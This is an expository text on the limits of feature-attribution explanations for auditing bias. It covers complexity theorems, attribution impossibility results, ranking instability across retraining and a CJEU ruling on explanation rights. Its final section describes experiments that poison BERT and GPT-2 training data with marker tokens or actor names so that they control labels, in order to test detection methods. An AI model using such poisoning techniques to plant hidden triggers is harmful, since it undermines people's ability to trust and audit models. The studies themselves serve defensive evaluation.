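Weld and Bansal describe a "central tension" between concise and accurate explanations in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018). They see choosing which details to omit as the main difficulty, and propose interactive explanations that let users ask for more detail until they are satisfied. A user who asked what would happen without the word "gay" would discover the problem at once, but a user who sees "stupid" and accepts it as grounds for the removal has no reason to ask.

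### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, studies the smallest error that an explanation of a given length can have. Rao treats an explanation as a function g that gives an output for every input, as LIME's formula does. Its complexity K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as the Kolmogorov complexity. For a model f, two definitions follow:

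explanation error ε(k) = smallest error of any explanation with K(g) ≤ k

explanation complexity κ(δ) = smallest k at which some explanation has an error of at most δ

The error can be either the average over typical inputs or the largest over all inputs. Explanation error and explanation complexity describe the same trade-off, the first starting from a limit on length and the second from a limit on error. If length is counted in words instead of bits, the table above gives an explanation error of 0.05 for one word, and an explanation complexity of two words for an error of at most 0.02.

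Rao proves in the complexity gap theorem that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes the model f, and suppose an explanation g has a smaller K(g) but agrees with f on every input. Then g and f are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f. This means K(f) cannot be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. A perfect explanation therefore needs as many bits as the shortest exact description of the model.

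The theorem shows only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input, which might be a string of random characters that nobody will ever type. Rao also derives a lower limit on the largest error, equal to the smallest possible gap between the model's output and any different output. For a classifier that outputs labels, this means the explanation gets at least one label wrong. For a toxicity score, the limit is zero, because a different score can be arbitrarily close to the model's.

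An error that is small on average can matter a lot if it is concentrated in one group. In the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw used, "gay" appeared in 0.5% of comments. An explanation that ignored the word could match the model on 99.5% of comments and be wrong about every comment containing it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the term homogeneity for whether explanations are equally good for different groups. An auditor can check this by measuring faithfulness separately on the comments that mention each group.

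### Short programs and readable explanations

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard an explanation is to read. The training code, training data and random seed together describe a trained model exactly, if the training is repeatable. But a person who read all three still couldn't say whether "gay" raises the toxicity score without running the program. Similarly, a few lines of code can fill a network with millions of pseudo-random weights, so the function it computes has a very short program, but nobody can read the network. Conversely, an alphabetical list of 10,000 banned words takes many bits, but anyone can look up a word in it.

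Rao acknowledges that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and suggests substitutes such as the number of features in a linear model or the number of nodes in a decision tree. These better reflect how much a reader must take in. But the gap theorem does not automatically apply to them, because its proof counts every possible program, including unreadable ones.

Some models are simple enough to explain briefly without losing accuracy. One word completely explains a classifier that flags every comment containing "killed" and no others. The gap theorem still holds, but nobody needs a simpler explanation than that. Rao states a general theorem that the explanation error is zero if the model's own complexity is within the reader's limit. A crude bias, such as rejecting every CV with the word "women's" in it, is therefore easy to explain briefly and faithfully.

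Another of Rao's theorems gives a minimum error for every explanation of every function whose output changes at a limited rate. The theorem does not account for cases such as a function that always outputs 0.3. This function meets the condition, but a very short program reproduces it without error.

### Explaining one prediction at a time

A local explanation has to match the model only in a neighbourhood of one input. Rao proves that, for a given number of bits, the largest local error cannot exceed the largest global error. This is because the best global explanation can also be used as a local one, and its largest error within the neighbourhood cannot be greater than its largest error anywhere.

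Rao also makes a stronger claim about functions of d inputs whose output changes at a rate of at most L. A local explanation with an error of at most δ within a distance r of the input would need only about log(Lr/δ) bits. Rao's construction for the whole range of inputs takes about (L/δ)^d × log(L/δ) bits, which grows exponentially with d.

The proof works for very small neighbourhoods, where the output barely changes and a single number describes it. For larger ones, Rao divides the neighbourhood into patches and describes a program that returns the right value for each patch. The count of bits includes r, δ and L but not these values, which depend on the model and which the program must store or compute.

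A comment of 20 different words has 2²⁰ (about a million) versions, one for each set of words that could be deleted. A classifier could in principle keep or remove each version independently of the others, and a full table of its decisions takes one bit per version. Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible tables of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the table, because there are too few short programs. Even a local explanation can therefore require about a million bits.

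An approximate explanation can be shorter than an exact one. For a function with random outputs, the inequality in Rao's proof supports the claim that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. For the 20-word comment, that limit is 189,000 bits, far longer than any readable list of words. Rao claims this of any explanation that isn't almost as long as the table, which is too strong, because a program that stores 60% of the table and guesses the rest is wrong on only about 20% of inputs.

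Trained classifiers are much more regular than random tables, so these figures are a worst case. Only measurement can show how much a short explanation of a real classifier loses. A faithful local explanation may also be useless for other inputs. Adding "gay" to a comment without "stupid" raises the score only from 0.05 to 0.35, which is below the removal threshold of 0.65, so the decision doesn't change. An auditor who explained only decisions about harmless comments would correctly report that the word had no effect on those decisions, but would miss its effect on insults.

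### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Besides hiding a bias, simplifying a decision rule can give the people who use it a reason to discriminate, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. They consider an organisation that ranks applicants and accepts those at the top. An applicant's true value depends on features such as qualifications, and not on membership of an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. But the ratio of A to D applicants rises with value. A simplified rule ignores some features and gives all applicants who match on the remaining ones the average value of that set.

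In a simplified version of one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, a job requires both a degree and a pass in a skills test, so an applicant is worth 1 with both and 0 otherwise. (The original gives people with only one qualification a tiny positive value, to avoid ties.) Each group has 1,000 applicants. In group A, 900 have a degree and 720 of those also pass the test. In group D, 100 have a degree and 20 of those pass.

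An employer who drops the test has to treat all 1,000 graduates alike. Of these, 740 would have passed, so each gets a score of 0.74. A graduate's group then helps predict whether they would have passed, because 80% of the graduates in group A would have passed but only 20% of those in group D.

| Graduate | Degree and test | Degree only | Degree and group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would pass | 1 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
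| Group A, would fail | 0 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Group D, would pass | 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Group D, would fail | 0 | 0.74 | 0.20 |

If the employer had the test results, knowing the group would not improve its predictions. When the results are missing, using the group makes the predictions more accurate on average, but it also ranks the 20 fully qualified people in group D below 180 people in group A who would have failed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens whenever a rule ignores group membership and averages together people of different value. They relate the result to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stopped employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, and one interpretation is that employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

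They also prove that for every simple rule, some more complex rule raises both the average value of the people accepted and group D's share of them. Here, the employer could keep the degree-only rule but put the 20 qualified graduates from group D first. With 20 places to fill, the average value would rise from 0.74 to 1, and group D's share from 10% to 100%.

However, the full rule is not necessarily better for group D. With 740 places, ranking by degree and test accepts all the qualified applicants, of whom 2.7% are from group D. The degree-only rule accepts 740 of the 1,000 graduates, about 10% of them from group D. Simplifying the rule raises the group's share here, but some of the people hired would have failed the test.

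These theorems are about rules that decide who gets a job. A post-hoc explanation does not change a complex model's decisions, so the theorems do not show that a short explanation harms anyone. They do apply if someone uses the explanation as a rule, for example if a recruiter reads that the model favours degrees and starts to screen CVs by degree.

The averaging also affects explanations that imitate a model on data about many people. Suppose a model uses the degree and the test, and an auditor imitates it with a small decision tree that can use only the degree and the group. The tree would score graduates 0.80 in group A and 0.20 in group D, although the model ignores the group, so the simplification would produce false evidence of bias. LIME is less prone to this error because it works with altered versions of a single text, so correlations across applicants don't affect the fit.

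An explanation that leaves out the group can mislead the group's members too. The explanation "the model accepts graduates" is correct for 80% of the graduates in group A but only 20% of those in group D. This is a failure of homogeneity, even though the model treats equally qualified people alike.

### A legal right to a concise explanation

Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read, and negligible error. Rao argues that an unrestricted model can be more complex than any explanation a person could read, so a readable explanation must contain errors, and that these errors stop being negligible as the model becomes more complex. But the proof relies on the lower limit described above, which does not depend on the model's complexity. Rao also treats capability and complexity as the same thing. The proof therefore shows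 only that a readable explanation of a sufficiently complex model must contain some errors, which could be rare or unimportant.

European law already requires explanations that are short and describe the real procedure. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a mobile phone company that had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court asked, in effect, whether this meant an exhaustive explanation. The Austrian court's expert thought the customer should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule over a year.

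The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. A company must still explain its system even if the system is complex. For a credit profile, the Austrian court could find it enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

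The judgment is compatible with the gap theorem because it requires an account of how a system handled one person's data, not a perfect imitation of the system. Rao lists three ways regulators can handle the trade-off: restrict the models, tolerate some error, or give up on readability. The judgment rules out the last of these for the decisions it covers. Rao also proposes rules that set a tolerable error for each purpose and its relevant inputs. This is closer to the Court's approach, although the Court set no figure for error.

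The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it supplied suggested very good credit. According to the Austrian court, the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy. The Court of Justice said that, if this was so, the company had to explain how it reached the actual result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see and may therefore examine more detail than the customer receives.

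The judgment does not settle how a company should choose between several short, true explanations. Suppose a lender refuses someone because of a low income and a postcode, and a change in either would have reversed the decision. "With a higher income, you would have been accepted" is concise and true, but it omits the postcode, which may be a proxy for ethnicity. The Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand how the system used them. A lender that mentioned only income would not meet that standard. But if the system used 200 items of data, naming them all would no longer be concise, and the judgment gives no rule for deciding which to leave out.

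## When importance scores cannot prove that a model is biased

The complexity gap theorem concerns explanations that are too short, but even exact scores for every feature can leave an auditor unable to tell whether a model is biased. Two models can have identical scores even though only one treats groups differently. Two models can also make identical predictions on the training data even though their scores point to different words.

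### Identical scores, different treatment

Consider the sentence "My neighbour is a ___", with four equally likely reference words for the blank. Two models give the completed sentences these toxicity scores:

| Word in the blank | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Christian | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| teacher | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| vegetarian | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

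With only one feature, the Shapley value is the model's output minus its average output over the reference words. Both models give "Muslim" a toxicity score of 0.60 and average 0.35 over the reference words, so the word's Shapley value is 0.25 in both. But replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" leaves Model A's score unchanged and lowers Model B's by 0.40. The Shapley value is correct for both models, but because it is the same, it does not show which model is unfair to Muslims.

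Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method with two properties:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output on the reference inputs (or its output at the baseline).
- The method is linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of simpler functions, its scores are the sums of the scores for those functions.

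Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns an auditor who uses the scores to decide how a model responds to changed inputs, for example whether it responds to a certain feature. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the auditor flags a model that does respond, over all such models. Specificity is the lowest probability that the auditor clears a model that does not respond, again over all such models. An auditor who ignores the scores and flags 30% of models at random has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, which sum to 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on complete and linear scores can raise this sum above 100%.

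The proof uses two models that have the same importance scores but respond differently. Any rule that relies only on these scores must flag both models with the same probability q, so its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity is at most 1 − q.

A function of one variable shows how to construct such models. Let x measure a possible proxy, the informality of a comment's style, from 0 to 1, with all values equally common in the reference data. For a comment with x = 0.5, compare three models:

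- f(x) = 0.5, which ignores style
- f(x) = x, which penalises informality
- f(x) = 1 − x, which rewards it

Each outputs 0.5 for this comment and averages 0.5 over the reference data, so style gets a score of zero in all three.

For other comments, the functions must be nonlinear. We can fix the output at x, choose any slope near x, and then raise or lower the function further away until its average has the required value. Integrated gradients has the same weakness, because in one variable its score is f(x) − f(b), where b is the baseline. With a baseline of 0, a function can start at 0.5, fall to 0.3 at x = 0.3, and then rise with a slope of 1, returning to 0.5 at x = 0.5. The score for a comment at x = 0.5 is then zero, although the output rises steeply there.

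Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If a model adds a function of style to a function of everything else, the method scores the two parts separately. Replacing the function of style with another that has the same score leaves every score unchanged.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires reference inputs outside the range the auditor is asking about, because it adjusts the functions there. The class of models must also include these adjusted functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The features must be continuous or have many possible values, and for Shapley values the theorem covers only the version that treats features as independent.

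A single word that can only be present or absent does not meet these conditions. If it is the only feature and appears in a share p of the reference texts, its score is (1 − p) × (output with the word − output without it), so an auditor can use the score to work out the effect of deleting the word.

Shapley values can still hide a word's effect when a text has several words, because they average that effect over combinations of the other words. Suppose a model gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.3 with neither "Muslim" nor "attack", 0.5 with "Muslim" alone, 0.7 with "attack" alone and 0.5 with both. Adding "Muslim" raises the score by 0.2 if "attack" is absent and lowers it by 0.2 if "attack" is present. The Shapley value of "Muslim" is the average of these changes, which is zero, although deleting the word from the full comment would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.7.

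Despite the theorem, the scores still have some value as evidence. If a model never uses a feature, the exact Shapley value under independence is zero, so a nonzero value proves that the model responds to the feature somewhere in the reference data. It does not prove that the model would treat a Christian differently from a Muslim in the same sentence, and a value of zero does not prove that the model is unbiased. The theorem is about the worst case in a whole class of models, and trained models may be easier to judge, so it does not show that auditors who use these scores usually do no better than chance.

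*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) treats this as a gap between faithfulness and informativeness. An explanation is informative only if it narrows down the model's possible behavior more than the prediction alone does, and a faithful explanation may not do this. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere because the output changes in steps. Reporting that gradient is faithful to the tree but doesn't distinguish it from any other decision tree.

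### Running the model on changed inputs

An auditor can avoid the first theorem's limit by running the model directly on the changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues also prove. In the example with the blank, one extra run with "Christian" distinguishes Model A from Model B. Occlusion is also a direct query, and the theorem does not cover it because occlusion scores are not complete.

Testing a feature with many possible values takes more runs. If a dependence changes the decision in at least 5% of the altered versions of a text, the chance that none of n random versions changes the decision is at most 0.95ⁿ. With 59 runs, the chance of missing the dependence falls below 5%.

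Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that auditors should define their question precisely, and that simply running the model repeatedly can then outperform more complex attribution methods. It is difficult to choose what to change in the input between runs. Attributions may still help by suggesting words that nobody had thought to test. Researchers have also automated counterfactual tests for language models.

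### Correlated words and retraining

Suppose that in the CVs used to train a recruitment model, the words "rugby" and "captain" always occur together. Training could produce either of these models:

- score = 0.9 × rugby + 0.1 × captain
- score = 0.1 × rugby + 0.9 × captain

Each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. Both models give every training CV the same score, which is 1 if it has both words and 0 if it has neither. But their importance rankings are opposite, so an auditor would conclude that the first model relies on a proxy for being male and the second on evidence of leadership.

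Both conclusions are correct. A woman who captained a netball team gets 0.1 from the first model and 0.9 from the second. The training data did not determine which rule the model would learn, so the rule may depend on chance events in training, such as the random starting weights.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this situation into a theorem about rankings of features. They define three properties:

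- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is higher.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

This use of "complete" is unrelated to whether scores sum to the output. Caraker and colleagues also summarise Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That summary is wrong because Shapley values have both properties.

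The theorem states that no ranking can have all three properties if training can produce two models that order a pair of correlated features in opposite ways. To see why, suppose the first model gives "rugby" a higher attribution than "captain", and the second does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one of the two words first. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the same word first for both models, so it is not faithful to one of them.

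The result follows mostly from the assumption, since a fixed ranking cannot agree with two models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. How much the result matters in practice depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking.

### How often rankings change

If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training method treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank higher, so two training runs disagree about their order half the time. Caraker and colleagues studied this mainly in gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. When the first tree uses one of two correlated features, that feature accounts for most of the signal they share, which leaves less for the other to explain.

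Their formula for an idealised model gives a ratio of 1 / (1 − ρ²) between the two attributions, where ρ is the correlation, so the ratio is 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. In simulations, the feature that came first was used only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on the depth of the trees. The formula therefore greatly overestimates the effect for real models.

Correlation between two features does not by itself make their importance ranking unstable. In medical data on breast tumours, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order in 48% of model pairs. Another two features, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped order in 2% of model pairs because one was clearly more important. Both figures include some variation from testing each model on different data. In a set of 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable.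 Across 77 public datasets, mostly tables of numbers rather than text, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order changed in more than 10% of 20 retrained models.

The text experiment used posts from 20 online newsgroups. Caraker and colleagues represented each post by which of 1,000 words it contained, weighted by how distinctive each word was, and trained 50 gradient boosting models. The top-ranked word was unstable for 60% of the posts, and the top three words for 91%. The rankings as a whole were much steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.905 between models. In the overall ranking, only two pairs of words changed order more than 10% of the time. "Eternal" and "hell" changed order most often, at 18.6%, although their correlation was only 0.37. Correlated words are therefore probably not the main reason the explanations of single posts changed. Near-ties between the leading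 words could also change them.

Caraker and colleagues also trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, five times on film reviews and ranked the words by attention weights. About 14.5% of neighbouring pairs were unstable. "Not" and "bad" changed order between 40% of pairs of models, but this means only that one model disagreed with the other four. Attention weights are also a doubtful measure of importance, so these results are weak evidence about text classifiers.

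Other studies suggest that the amount of instability varies a lot:

- *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compared word-level explanations from equivalent language models. In one experiment the explanations were almost perfectly stable for texts in their normal word order, and shuffling the words changed the stability significantly.
- *Signal or noise?* found an average correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from heart-trace classifiers trained with different random seeds, although all the models were accurate.
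- *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared image classifiers that predicted the same class for the same image. Changing the starting weights altered the attributions more than changing the order of the training data did.

An auditor therefore cannot tell in advance whether retraining a text model would change its ranking, but can find out by training the model a few more times.

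### The fairness-audit corollary

Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to an auditor who trains one model and flags it if a proxy outranks a correlated, legitimate feature. They argue that if the two features are similarly important on average, the auditor is as likely to flag the model as not, and two auditors with separately trained models will disagree half the time.

This is exact only if the two features have equal average importance, but the corollary also allows for a difference that is small compared with the variation between models. By Caraker and colleagues' formula, the chance that a model reverses the average order is Φ(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the average difference between the two attributions, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, only 16% of models reverse the order and two auditors disagree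 27% of the time, which is better than a coin flip but still a poor basis for a finding of discrimination.

The corollary also depends on the auditor's decision rule. An auditor who flags any model whose attribution for the proxy exceeds a fixed threshold is not comparing two features. In the CV example, an auditor using a threshold of 0.05 on the weights would flag both models.

Two auditors can disagree about whether a model is biased and both be right if they examined models trained with different random seeds. Caraker and colleagues write that a finding of bias based on importance scores would depend on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute. But their theorem assumes that the attributions are faithful, so when a different seed changes the scores, the features that the model relies on have changed too.

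Retraining a model can also change the explanations people get for their own cases. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the main reason varied between models. For example, it might be a low salary under one model and a low bonus under another.

### Averaging over many models

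Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which trains many models and averages each feature's absolute Shapley values across them. If half the recruitment models give the two words weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half give them 0.1 and 0.9, both words average 0.5. The words then tie in the ranking, which is stable because it no longer puts one of them first.

Averaging also steadies the order of features that differ in importance. To keep the chance of reversing a pair at 5% or less, the formula requires about

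M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. If the difference Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two tumour measures, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so the formula requires about 120. In the experiment, their order still changed 29.8% of the time with averages over 25 models. It never changed with 50, but there were only 50 models to draw from.

Averaging across models removes information about which of the tied features a particular model relies on more. If the company uses the recruitment model with a weight of 0.9 on "rugby", the average of 0.5 understates that model's reliance on the proxy. Knowing that other models would have treated her better does not help a woman whom this model rejected. Absolute values also hide whether a word raised or lowered the score. The Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure "actually applied". An explanation of the model in use fits that requirement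 better than an average that includes models the company did not use.

Training many models also requires the company's data and training code, which an outside auditor may not have. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, such as a lender that would prefer not to reveal why it refused a loan. Such a company could exploit unstable rankings by training several models and picking a favourable ranking. If each training run has an even chance of ranking the proxy lower, five runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one favourable ranking. Switching to that model might be an improvement, but publishing its ranking while using another model would be deceptive, so the auditor needs to check that the ranking comes from the model in use.

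### Which audits the theorems affect

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies even to a single model that is never retrained, whereas Caraker and colleagues' theorem matters only when a conclusion has to hold for more than one model. Caraker and colleagues say that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking.

| The auditor's question | Limit on importance scores | More direct check |
|---|---|---|
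| Would this model treat the same text differently if it named another group? | Complete and linear scores give no general guarantee | Swap the group and run the model |
| Does this model give a proxy a higher attribution than a correlated feature? | None from retraining, but the order does not show the effect of a swap | Change each feature separately |
| Does the company's training process tend to produce models that rely on the proxy? | One model's ranking may not be typical | Repeat the swap test on several trained models |
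| Has a new version of the model become less biased? | A change in ranking may be due to chance in training | Run the same swap tests on both versions |

Changing correlated features separately can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If "rugby" and "captain" always occur together there, a CV with only one of them is such an input. The model's response to it shows which word the model relies on, but affects real applicants only if some of them submit CVs like it.

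Neither theorem limits an audit of group disparity, which needs only the model's predictions and the correct labels. As long as the two words occur together, the two recruitment models accept the same people and have the same disparity between men and women. The models differ once someone who has captained a team in another sport applies.

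## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers plant shortcuts in models to measure how often attribution methods mislead auditors who examine trained models, which the theorems on importance scores don't show. They change the training data so that a chosen word predicts the label, confirm that the model has learned to rely on it, and then count how often each method finds it. An ordinary classifier doesn't work for this test because researchers don't already know which words it uses. If its explanation gives "gay" a high score, the model may have used the word or the method may have made a mistake, and the explanation alone doesn't show which.

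### Marker words in text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues used a set of short film reviews, a set of long ones, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They invented tokens that appeared nowhere in these texts, inserted them at random positions in copies of existing texts, and let the tokens decide the label. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

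- Single token: one marker always means label 0, and another always means label 1.
- Token in context: the marker decides the label only if a further invented token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both markers are in the text, and the one that comes first decides the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also added just one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token predicted the label on its own.

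After training on the mixed data, BERT labeled at least 99.7% of the marked test texts correctly in every setting. A model trained only on the original data got 50% of the same texts right, which is no better than chance, so the markers must be the right explanation for BERT's high accuracy. On ordinary texts, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so the models trained on mixed data still worked as classifiers.

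The main measure is precision. For a single marker, it is the share of texts in which the method ranks the marker first. For two tokens, it is the share of the top two places that they fill, so a method that always finds only one of them scores 0.5. Random rankings scored 0.10 or less. The table shows the range of precision across the three datasets for a good configuration of each method.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
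|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |

The gradient norm was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that carry information past each layer. For the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single markers and would have looked perfect in a test with only those, but its precision fell to 0.35 on the token-in-context shortcut in long reviews.

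Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking the norm reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. With the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, integrated gradients did no better on BERT than gradient times input. For LIME, replacing removed words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than replacing them with the mask token, probably because BERT's fine-tuning data contained the unknown-word token but not the mask token. In short reviews with the token-in-context shortcut, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token.

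Precision may also not reflect how much of a shortcut a short explanation leaves out. For the token-in-context shortcut in long reviews, LIME had a precision of 0.77 on BERT, but a reader would have needed to check the top 97 tokens on average to find both parts of the shortcut, compared with 2 for the gradient norm. A five-word LIME explanation would often have shown only part of the shortcut.

These figures come from one trained model per setting, so they don't show how much retraining would change them. The markers also had no meaning before the experiment, whereas BERT has learned a great deal about "she" or "Muslim" before fine-tuning.

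### Gender words with a known effect

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used real gender words instead of invented tokens. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each, changing only the gendered words. The classifier had to identify which version it was given. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which uses the same sentences, points out that knowing that gender must affect the prediction is in a way the same as knowing the right explanation.

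Wilming and colleagues measured the share of the total attribution that fell on the changed words. When they changed only the words for a sentence's subject, most methods put less than 25% of the attribution on those words, although the trained BERT models classified 90% to 99% of these sentences correctly. Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT, ahead of plain gradients. This contradicts the ranking in the table above.

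The scoring may explain part of this difference. Because gradient norms cannot cancel out, the scores of many unimportant words can add up to a large total. If a pronoun scores 5 and each of the other 19 words in a sentence scores 1, the pronoun ranks first but has only 5/24, or 21%, of the attribution.

A more serious problem is that the benchmark defines a correct explanation by the data, not by what the model computed. Suppose BERT learned to associate "kitchen" with women in its initial training, and the classifier still uses that association. An explanation that highlights "kitchen" is then faithful, but the benchmark counts it as an error. The scores improved when Wilming and colleagues retrained or fine-tuned BERT's embeddings on the balanced sentences, and they attribute some of the earlier errors to leftover gender bias. They acknowledge that a developer could not tell whether a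 highlighted word reflects a biased model or some other artefact.

### When the user does not know what to look for

Auditors usually don't know which shortcuts a model may have learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with image models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if each of the signals did this for fewer than 10%.

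Attribution maps colour the parts of an image that mattered to the prediction. Each map was scored on its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal, with 1 meaning identical. On images with the tag, the maps of models that relied on it scored 0.47 to 0.88. The maps of normal models scored 0.41 to 0.81, although these models ignored the tag. For dog breeds, plain gradients scored higher when the model did not use the tag (0.76) than when it did (0.71). An auditor could therefore have reported a shortcut that did not exist. No method reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

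Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of the two kinds of model on such images and concluded that a user would not notice the problem from the maps. Their figures are hard to interpret, because three of the four methods had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. The maps therefore did differ between the two kinds of model, although they could not highlight a tag that wasn't in the image.

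They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among participants who had received no warning about shortcuts, the median answer for a classifier with a planted shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made these participants less confident, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had received a warning, the median fell to 2 only for those who saw scores for named concepts, including the planted one.

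Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 image models with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained a separate classifier on explanations from 140 of these models to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on the other 60. When the explanations came from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the second set, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even for images that lacked the artefact and belonged to an unaffected class. People could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those explanations.

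Cardozo and colleagues also tested the earlier measures on artificial maps. The measure for known shortcuts gave an ideal map a score of 1.000 and pure noise 0.965, so it hardly distinguished them. Their classifier was right 82% of the time with the ideal maps and 51% with noise.

The two studies are compatible. The classifier had been trained on 70 models with exactly the shortcut it was meant to detect, so the shortcut was unknown only in that no person had to see it. An auditor copying this approach would have to train dozens of models with the suspected bias. Anyone who can specify the bias that precisely can usually run a counterfactual test instead, which takes much less work.

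Both studies used images, so the results may not carry over to text. A pronoun is like the hospital tag because a reader can recognise it in a list of important words. Writing style is more like the blur because it is spread across the whole input and no single part shows it.

### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025), the planted words were ordinary names. The training data paired one actor with positive film reviews and another with negative ones, and the classifier was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but they had a large effect:

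| Review | Accuracy with the original name | Accuracy with the misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% |

When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points when each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and 20% of those reviews contradicted the pattern.

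To find where the model processed the names, Eshuijs and colleagues ran it on a review with a planted name and replaced one component's activity with its activity for a neutral name. If this changed the output, the component was part of the shortcut. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect. They used information about the name from earlier layers to shift the output towards one label, so the model was in effect selecting a label before it had processed the whole review.

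Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into an attribution method called head-based token attribution. It first selects the heads whose output favours one label over the other by more than a threshold. It then calculates:

score of token i = sum over the selected heads of (attention to token i × support for one label that the head reads from token i)

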